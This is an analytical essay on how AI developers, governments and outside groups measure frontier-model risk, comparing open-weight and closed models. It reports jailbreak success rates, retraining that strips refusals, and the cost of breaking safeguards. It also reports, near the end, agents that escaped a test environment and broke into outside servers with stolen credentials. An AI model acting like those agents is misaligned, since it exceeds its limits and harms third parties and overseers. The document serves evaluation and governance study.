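Company frameworks refer to competitors' models in two ways. Some let a developer relax its safeguards after a rival releases something similar. Others build the rival's model into the capability threshold itself. The Frontier Model Forum summarised its six members' positions in June 2025, before Anthropic's revision of February 2026:

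| Developer | What a rival's model can change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may adjust its safeguards if another company has released a similarly capable system without comparable protection | Confirm that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic | It may reconsider required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures | Stay more cautious than the rival and press for regulation |
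| Google | It may lower its security level if its model is not meaningfully different from widely available ones | Those models must not have demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks |
| Microsoft | It measures uplift beyond current tools, including open-weight models | None listed |
| Meta | It counts only outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, do not already allow | None listed |
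| Amazon | It measures "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools | None listed |

Outsiders are more likely to notice when OpenAI relies on a rival's release than when Microsoft does, because OpenAI has to announce that it is relaxing a safeguard. A Microsoft model that adds little risk beyond that of a downloadable model never crosses the threshold, so Microsoft would have nothing to announce.

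OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises to stay more protective than a rival require little if that rival is an open-weight model. In the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. A closed developer could drop most of its own protections and still be more protective than that model.

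Google's condition has a different weakness. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models cannot see how people use downloaded copies. If someone used one in a serious attack, investigators might never identify the model, and Google could still treat it as not having demonstrably caused harm.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also allows comparisons with other models, but as a way of gathering evidence about a risk. One method it suggests is a market analysis of what other models can do. Such an analysis does not itself excuse a developer from anything.

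The exemptions come from a separate provision on models that are "similarly safe or safer" than another. Developers must normally have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online reference article, they can skip this if they show their model is similarly safe to one that already complies with the code, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they also need not publish summaries of their safety framework and model report for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

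The reference model must therefore have passed an assessment, not just be available. If an open-weight developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards, Microsoft's threshold becomes harder to cross, but nobody gains an exemption under the European provision. But the comparison rests partly on benchmark scores, and the gap between two models can double when someone switches from public to private tests. A developer that chooses the benchmarks could make its model look closer to the reference than it is.

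### Whether the baseline should move

The best reason to let the baseline move is that restricting a closed model achieves little once attackers can download an equivalent. The restriction may even help attackers by taking a tool away from law-abiding defenders. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. A company facing attacks like these needs a model at least as good as the attacker's.

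A safeguard can be worth having even if it works for only a few months. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders, and a reviewer who dismisses a jailbreak because an open-weight model will soon catch up gives up that time. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, and by September it considered GLM-5.3 similarly capable. In between, the selected organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

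Small increases, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", are a more serious problem. An amateur might have a 2 per cent chance of completing a certain attack with today's tools, and a rule might require extra safeguards for any model that raises that chance by at least five percentage points. If ten developers then release models one after another, each adding four points to the last, none of them triggers the rule, yet the amateur's chance rises to 42 per cent. If the baseline had stayed at 2 per cent, the second model would have triggered the rule.

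A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. The Forum warns that it could hold back a careful developer while others use weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A developer might have to keep blocking a task for years after every competitor had allowed it. California's compromise, which keeps textbooks in the baseline but leaves out other AI models, would prevent developers from citing each other's models to justify the risks of their own.

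Whoever applies a moving baseline must also decide which rival models count and how to compare them. In AISI's July tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5. Someone rating a jailbreak of Opus 4.6 could therefore find no capability gain using the short tasks, but some gain using the simulated attack. They would also have to decide whether to count a model that is free to download but may need hardware that few amateurs can afford.

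A closed developer can use open-weight models both to excuse its own flaws and to warn about its competitors. In June, Anthropic cited Kimi K2.7 as evidence that Amazon's jailbreak was minor. In September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors", although they accepted that the model could also help defenders. The two positions are compatible because both compare a model with what attackers could already get. The jailbreak added little because attackers could get the same help by downloading Kimi K2.7. GLM-5.3 gave them something new because they had no access to Mythos Preview, the closed model that had the skill first.

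But the second argument works only if the safeguards on closed models hold. Anthropic reports that the techniques it used on GLM-5.3 failed against its own protected models, which is also good advertising for those models. If attackers can get similar help from a jailbroken closed model, GLM-5.3 adds less danger than Anthropic suggests. Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2024 against assuming that closed models are safer without examining how well their safeguards work. Z.ai could also argue that if Anthropic counts competitors' commercial models when it rates a jailbreak of Fable 5, it should count them when it judges an open-weight release.

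The companies that use these baselines have not agreed on whether to keep them fixed or let them move. The Frontier Model Forum called the choice "an open question" that would benefit from common practice across the industry. It mentioned one approach in which developers keep their standards at least as strict as the current norm and share enough information for others to do the same, but this would not prevent risk creep if the norm weakened.

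Developers could avoid part of the problem by publishing two ratings, one against current tools and one against the tools available on a fixed date. In November, the hypothetical jailbreak of Fable 5 would be CJS-0 against current tools and CJS-3 against those of June. Anthropic could reasonably conclude from the first rating that blocking the technique would do little to stop attackers, and a hospital could conclude from the second that its network faced a danger that had not existed in the spring.

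## How open-weight models are tested and who speaks for their developers

The open-weight models that supply this baseline are also hard to rate. When Anthropic judges Fable 5, it can take into account the classifiers that screen requests, the staff who watch for misuse and its power to close accounts. None of these protections apply to a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, which the user can keep permanently and train to stop refusing requests. Testers therefore have to decide whether to examine the model its developer released or a version an attacker could make from it.

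### What a jailbreak rating can mean

CAISI distinguishes model-level safeguards, such as refusal training, which are part of the downloaded weights, from system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, which run on the developer's servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards, no matter how well the safeguards resist hostile prompts.

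Anthropic's CJS scale is hard to apply to open-weight models because reviewers may measure capability gain against different baselines. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes a downloadable model write attack code. One reviewer could score the capability gain at zero and stop at CJS-0, because an attacker could already get the same help by removing the refusals from a private copy. Another might compare the result with what the model does when its refusals work, and find a large gain. The developer could not fix copies people had already downloaded, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for raising a level, so the second reviewer might rate the same prompt CJS-4.

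Neither rating would be much use to an open-weight developer. A closed developer needs a severity rating to decide how quickly to fix a jailbreak, but an open-weight developer can fix only its own online service and its next model. The rating does help in judging the risk from amateurs, because copying a prompt takes less skill than retraining a model. But the developer's most important decision is whether to release the weights, and for that it needs to know what the model could do without any safeguards.

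### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that other open-weight developers had reported only how often the released version refused unsafe requests. They imagined a technically skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain such a model but not build one from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained gpt-oss until it refused almost nothing, then trained it further in biology and hacking.

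The researchers compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most a jailbreak could get from it.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four main tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin, and it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four further tests, which OpenAI ran with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

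The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. It still scored below o3 on every test, and neither model could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

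According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI released the weights.

This approach suits open-weight models because it measures what an attacker could end up with. But OpenAI chose the threshold and the comparison models, did the retraining and judged the result, with feedback from SecureBio, METR and other outsiders. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. However, their training data was small and included no newly discovered flaws in real software, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more capability out of the model.

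They also tested a safeguard that stays in the weights. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability but no such reduction. Removing such data more thoroughly may still work, but this attempt offered little protection.

The result was reassuring largely because gpt-oss was not capable enough to be very dangerous. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. A developer could add a classifier to a closed model at that level and release it, but an open-weight developer would have to find a safeguard that survived retraining or keep the weights private.

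### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi

President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. Its tests of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models measure mainly how far they are behind American ones:

| Published | Model | Compared with | Tests | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 | 19 benchmarks | The best US model led on almost every benchmark |
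| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and DeepSeek models | Eight ability benchmarks and a censorship test | The best Chinese model yet, but behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind the best US models |
| July 2026, with the UK's AISI | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 and unnamed US models | One set of hacking tasks and one simulated network | Ahead of GLM-5.2, well behind the best US models |

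The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation also tested safeguards. CAISI reported that, under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The testers also counted how often models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Repeating such claims matters to a company choosing a chatbot, but it is a different kind of danger from helping someone build a weapon.

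Howard Lutnick announced the findings by declaring that "American AI dominates", and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI was more careful. According to MeriTalk, it cautioned that its measurements had "methodological limitations" and said it was not asserting any model's superiority. Just Security later published an article arguing for testing and restricting Chinese AI, based partly on CAISI's results, including the finding that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. The article acknowledged that users can inspect open-weight models and run them entirely on American hardware, which protects users from some of the risks.

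For the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI combined the benchmarks with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability, *a*, and each task's difficulty, *d*. On CAISI's scale, where 400 points means ten times the odds of success, the chance that a model solves a task is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so V4 Pro would have about one chance in fifteen of solving a task that GPT-5.5 had an even chance of solving. But the gap varied widely between subjects. CAISI (2026) gives scores of 71 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 32 per cent for V4 Pro on hacking challenges, but 96 and 90 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions. The method weighted the five fields equally, so choosing different fields could have produced a different lag.

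On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro performed about as well as models released only two months earlier. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of those benchmarks were not public, so DeepSeek was less likely to have trained on their questions. The Council on Foreign Relations also points out that DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, broadly in line with other estimates of about seven. In the open-model newsletter *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) highlighted CAISI's finding that the gap was widening.

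CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because it excluded American models that cost much more per word or performed much worse than V4 Pro. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025, CAISI had reported that a comparable American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best. CAISI published the newer result even though it was less flattering to American models, which is some evidence that it does not simply advertise American products.

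### The comparison for Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. In one test, models had to turn 41 recent flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the leading American models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

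The two institutes did not name the American models. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives their average score on the browser test as 76.2 per cent. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, dated two weeks earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38 per cent on the same test and GPT-5.5 scored 41. Compared with these two models, both already on sale, Kimi K3 would have looked slightly behind instead of far behind. The choice of rivals made a large difference to the headline, although small differences in score mean little, since GLM-5.2's own score differed by about three points between the reports.

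The testers also switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards. This is sensible for measuring which country has the most capable models, but less useful for judging the danger to the public. Criminals would soon be able to download Kimi K3, whose own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, but they would have to find a jailbreak or steal the weights to get the American models' full abilities.

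CAISI also did not settle how dangerous open-weight models could become. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, it tested every model with its refusal training intact, so it calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved writing working attacks. OpenAI's researchers had removed gpt-oss's refusals and then trained it to be more dangerous, so their tests and CAISI's measured different things.

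In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If so, a model might pass a benchmark and still be unsafe to install in a power station.

### FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Researchers at FAR.AI tested V4 Pro's safeguards in May 2026 with requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request, but three jailbreaks succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every field (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). With the jailbreaks, the model kept nearly all its skill in biology, chemistry and coding.

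None of the jailbreaks needed expertise in machine learning. The slowest took about two and a half hours of work and the fastest about 15 minutes. Someone had already shared the fastest one on social media for use against an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on V4 Pro unchanged.

Struppek and colleagues note that DeepSeek cannot fix copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. But they ran all their tests through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added a classifier or blocked a well-known technique. The result is therefore evidence of both poor safeguards at DeepSeek and a risk in open release. They tested no closed model for comparison. They also did not measure how much the answers added to what people could find elsewhere, so a very high success rate does not by itself mean a large capability gain.

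### The July 2026 open letter

American technology companies jointly defended open weights in July 2026, amid reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter in his first post on X (Lichtenberg, 2026). Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists 25 original signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, IBM and Mozilla. Amazon, Google and OpenAI signed later. The letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

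The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that closed models can also fail or leak, that defenders need tools as good as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find and fix problems in models they can inspect. They asked for more computing power for researchers and public investment in shared evaluation methods, and they opposed "premature restrictions". They did not propose a threshold or a test that an open-weight model should pass before release.

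Many of the signatories had a commercial interest in open-weight AI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips. Hugging Face runs the website from which CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2. Mistral and Meta had released open-weight models, and Lambert and Brand (2026) reported in October that Meta had returned to releasing them. Cohere, whose chief executive later accused the leading closed developers of forming a "cartel", also signed. Its co-founder Nick Frosst wrote on X that people who use AI should control it, because otherwise it becomes "tech oligarchy control" (BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*).

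OpenAI's position was less clear. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as opposed to open models. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* cites a post in which Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued against a world dominated by open-weight models. OpenAI signed the letter soon afterwards. The letter did not strictly contradict Ball's view, because it opposed bans but left room for closed models at the frontier. Fortune (2026) still asked whether the largest companies' support was genuine.

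Open-weight developers therefore have some voice in writing standards. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord. But most of these companies also sell closed models or the computing power to run them. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, whose models often set the baseline, did not sign the letter, and a campaign for "American AI Leadership" is unlikely to represent them.

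### Amodei's reply

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). On 27 July Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models. He called models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would protect AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals.

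Amodei was most worried that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States, whether or not it released the weights. To prevent this, he wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. To reduce misuse, he wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He thought the tests would be effective only if China took part, and that it might agree to in order to prevent biological attacks.

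He disagreed with the signatories about who gains from wide access. He argued that in biology, attackers with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defenders would need years to develop and distribute a vaccine. The letter's main examples came from software, where defenders can often publish a fix within days. Neither argument applies equally well to both fields, which supports Amodei's view that testers should examine each danger separately instead of assuming that openness helps or harms.

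Amodei also thought developers might find ways to make open-weight models safer, and mentioned research by AE Studio and Anthropic on training models in separable parts. If a developer could leave out the part that held dangerous knowledge, the safeguard might keep working after release. Testers would still have to check how easily someone could train that knowledge back in.

### The framework from Shanghai

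The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, also published their own risk framework in 2025. It analyses each danger by where people use the model, who might misuse it and what it can do. A "yellow line" gives early warning of a threat, and a "red line" marks an unacceptable outcome. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine use. Those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and developers should suspend development or deployment of those in the red zone.

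Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies this to 18 models, 13 of them open-weight. They include Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, American ones from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and one from Mistral. The researchers tested for seven dangers:

- **Cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research.** No model crossed the yellow line for either.
- **Biological and chemical weapons.** The researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone.
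- **Persuasion and manipulation.** Most models were in the yellow zone, because they changed people's opinions effectively.
- **Deception and self-replication.** Most were in the green zone, but some models that reason step by step were in the yellow one.
- **Collusion between AI agents.** The researchers tested for this but did not assign a zone.

No model crossed a red line. The researchers stopped adding models in July 2025, so the results are old, but the choice of dangers is still informative. Anthropic's jailbreak scale covers only hacking, and California's definition of catastrophic risk does not list persuasion. A developer that adopted the Shanghai framework would have to worry about some models that neither American measure covers.

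The framework does not favour open-weight models either. Developers cannot control how people deploy a model once they have downloaded it, so the framework, read strictly, would bar developers from releasing the weights of any model in the yellow zone. Most of the models in the study would fall in that zone on their persuasion results alone. The researchers ran some of their evaluations with Inspect, testing software written by the UK's AISI, so Chinese and Western testers already share some tools even though they set different risk thresholds. But the framework comes from a research laboratory and a safety organisation, and DeepSeek and Moonshot may not agree with it.

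### Whether open-weight models should face stricter tests

David Sacks and other critics argue that scrutiny of open-weight models could become regulatory capture. Open-weight developers would be unable to follow some of the rules that closed developers have proposed. Demis Hassabis, for example, wants developers to fix critical vulnerabilities after release. Google can do this on its own servers at little extra cost, but Mistral could not repair copies of its weights on thousands of private machines. If the duty became a condition of selling in the United States, it would raise rivals' costs in the way Salop and Scheffman described.

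Mandatory testing for everyone, as Amodei proposes, might have much the same effect on the most capable open-weight models as the ban he opposes, although it sounds more neutral. This could happen if testers gave a closed Anthropic model credit for its classifiers and found it safe enough, then retrained an equally capable open-weight model and found it too dangerous. Anthropic could then sell its model, but the open-weight developer could not release the weights. Anthropic would gain commercially from this, whatever its motives.

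The different results might still be right. If testers miss a dangerous ability in both models and discover it a month later, the closed developer can block it within days. People who downloaded the open-weight model would still have the ability, and the public would remain exposed until it had better defences, which could take years. Anthropic was able to obey Lutnick's order in June by shutting down Fable 5, but no open-weight developer could have obeyed a similar order. Requiring a larger margin of safety before an irreversible release is therefore reasonable.

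A fair rule would judge open-weight and closed developers by the same test, which is how much harm a determined attacker could do with what they could actually get. Testers would retrain an open-weight model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They would attack a closed model's safeguards and consider whether someone could steal its weights. Closed developers would get credit only for safeguards that worked. The law firm Mishcon de Reya takes a similar view in its analysis of Amodei's proposals. It finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies. It wants regulators to consider capability, risk and enforceable controls, not openness alone.

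Open-weight developers can pass a worst-case test if their models are weak enough, as gpt-oss did. Mistral, which has released open weights, also signed the whole European code of practice, so at least one such company thought it could accept detailed safety rules. The cost of testing would be modest for an established developer. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, so a test using a million dollars of computing would have cost it about 1 per cent of that. A university group could not afford this, but Amodei and Hassabis would exempt less capable models, and a government laboratory could do the retraining at public expense.

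Enforcement is harder because American officials can penalise Meta or Amazon for releasing weights without a test but have little power over a developer in Beijing. If only American companies had to pass the test, the rule could hold back open-weight models that defenders might prefer, while attackers kept downloading Chinese ones.

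## Safety tests written by outside groups

Developers and governments wrote most of the scales and thresholds for judging how dangerous a model is. Some non-profits, consortia and testing companies publish their own measures, and since October 2026 a few have had agreements to work inside Anthropic or OpenAI. These outside groups still depend on developers for access to the models. They also need some idea of how good a safeguard can reasonably be, and they often get it from what the best-protected companies have already built.

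### The cost of breaking four models

In July 2026 FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get past the safeguards of four leading closed models. Its researchers used the same jailbreaks on each model to request help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, explosive, and radiological or nuclear weapons. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of these five fields.

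| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 assembled at random | Among 500 assembled with expert guidance | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

About 6 per cent of random jailbreaks were universal on Grok, and about 2 per cent on Gemini. With expert guidance, the shares rose to 77 per cent on Grok and 46 per cent on Gemini. On Grok, finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks cost $24 on average.

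Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may still be vulnerable, even though no attack succeeded against them. An attack with a true success rate of about 3 in 1,000 could fail a thousand times in a row, so FAR.AI gives only a minimum cost for these two models. It also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and these can be more powerful.

Developers' own reports can give a different impression from outside tests. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), developers usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor. Expert-guided testing found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. If xAI had reported only that comparison, readers would have seen a real improvement but not that Grok 4.5 still had the worst result of the four models.

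Under Anthropic's jailbreak scale, xAI and Google could each excuse a jailbreak by pointing to the other's model. Both models look cheap to break on the leaderboard, but the dollar figure measures only how hard it is to get past the safeguards, not how much the answers would add to what an attacker could already do.

### A minimum standard based on existing defences

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the results. The standard lists common types of jailbreak and requires developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against them, so that no known or easily found version can reliably get working help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues based it on defences that several developers had already described publicly and put into their products. They say a model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but one that fails it is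 easy to break in ways that better engineering could prevent.

Two of Google's competitors withstood every attack in the test, so Google can't easily argue that the standard is impossible to meet. A government could also adopt the standard without waiting for new research, and FAR.AI suggests using it when public bodies buy AI systems.

Developers also indirectly determine how strict the standard is. If no company has built a defence against some dangerous attack, the standard won't require one. It will become stricter if the leading companies keep investing in safeguards, and may stay where it is if they all stop. The developers with the strongest safeguards have the least work to do to meet the standard, while their competitors have to catch up. A product standard can raise rivals' costs in this way, though its requirements may be entirely justified.

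Open-weight developers would find the standard especially hard to meet. FAR.AI recommends several layers of protection, including separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs, but users who download a model can run it without those filters. FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May suggests that refusal training alone would not be enough.

FAR.AI chose the attacks, the 75 per cent cut-off and the models. It withheld some attacks, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for the test, but gave the affected companies full transcripts of the successful jailbreaks. FAR.AI also tests unreleased models for many developers, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them, but it still published results that embarrassed two of the largest.

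### A consortium's benchmark and a commercial index

MLCommons is a consortium that writes benchmarks for the AI industry. Its members, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, pay fees towards its work. Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, tests a model with thousands of prompts in twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. Developers can practise on one set of prompts, but the official test uses a hidden set.

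AILuminate grades models from "poor" to "excellent", partly by comparing them with a reference based on small open-weight models. A model gets the middle grade, "good", if it gives between half and one and a half times as many unsafe answers as the reference. For example, if the reference gave unsafe answers to 2 per cent of prompts, a model would be graded "good" if it did so for between 1 and 3 per cent. If MLCommons then adopted a safer reference with a rate of 1 per cent, a model with a rate of 2 per cent would drop to "fair" without having changed. Safer open-weight models could therefore make closed developers look worse on AILuminate, whereas more capable ones make closed developers' flaws look less serious on Anthropic's jailbreak scale.

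The consortium's AI Risk and Reliability working group later wrote a separate jailbreak test. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes its main measure as the "Resilience Gap", the difference between how safely a model behaves normally and under attack. A model that gave unsafe answers to 2 per cent of ordinary requests and 22 per cent of jailbreaks would have a gap of 20 percentage points. A model that gave unsafe answers to half of each would have no gap, so a buyer needs to see both rates.

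Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. A model that refused every request would be safe but useless, so the index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers similar harmless ones, and gives more weight to the refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) lists five component tests, four of them adapted from public tests, including CyberSecEval, which Meta developed. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth to test whether models still refuse harmful requests under common jailbreaks.

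| | AI Security Leaderboard | AILuminate | Artificial Analysis Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | FAR.AI | Working groups that include developers' employees | Artificial Analysis, using four existing public tests |
| Who paid | FAR.AI, a non-profit | MLCommons, partly from members' fees | Artificial Analysis, with support from industry partners for the launch |
| What developers can see | The types of attack, though FAR.AI held some attacks back | Practice prompts, but not the official ones | The public tests on which four of the five parts are based |

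Industry partners also influenced which harms the Safety Index covers. It includes only harms that have no legitimate use, that almost everyone condemns and that the partners considered most worrying. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgment or context. Artificial Analysis developed an accompanying list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, and 24 other organisations, including Hugging Face, Nous Research and Prime Intellect, supported the work. People who release or host open-weight models therefore had a larger role in this measure than in Anthropic's jailbreak scale. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the list of partners.

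Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, with any filters in place, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This is sensible because it reflects what an attacker could get in each case. The approach is still more lenient towards open-weight models than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, in which researchers trained away the refusals.

Other outsiders grade the companies instead of their models. SaferAI scored the companies' published frameworks, and an independent panel assigns the grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

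### Why evaluators want to work inside companies

All these groups can test a finished model from outside, but some dangers appear earlier. OpenAI disclosed in July that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no test of a final model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that the danger often depends as much on a company's procedures as on the model. An outsider with an ordinary account can't tell whether anyone is monitoring the agents that a developer uses internally.

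In September, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the governance research centre GovAI, recommended that such assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate concerns.

Publication rights were harder to agree on. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. One proposal would have employees watch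 the evaluators at work, and another would bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

A developer can unintentionally hide a risk by protecting its secrets. For example, details of a new training method might help a competitor, but they might also explain why a model learned to deceive its supervisors.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work inside the company. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, reports that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. It adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

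Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

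These terms give METR much more freedom than it had at OpenAI in June. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

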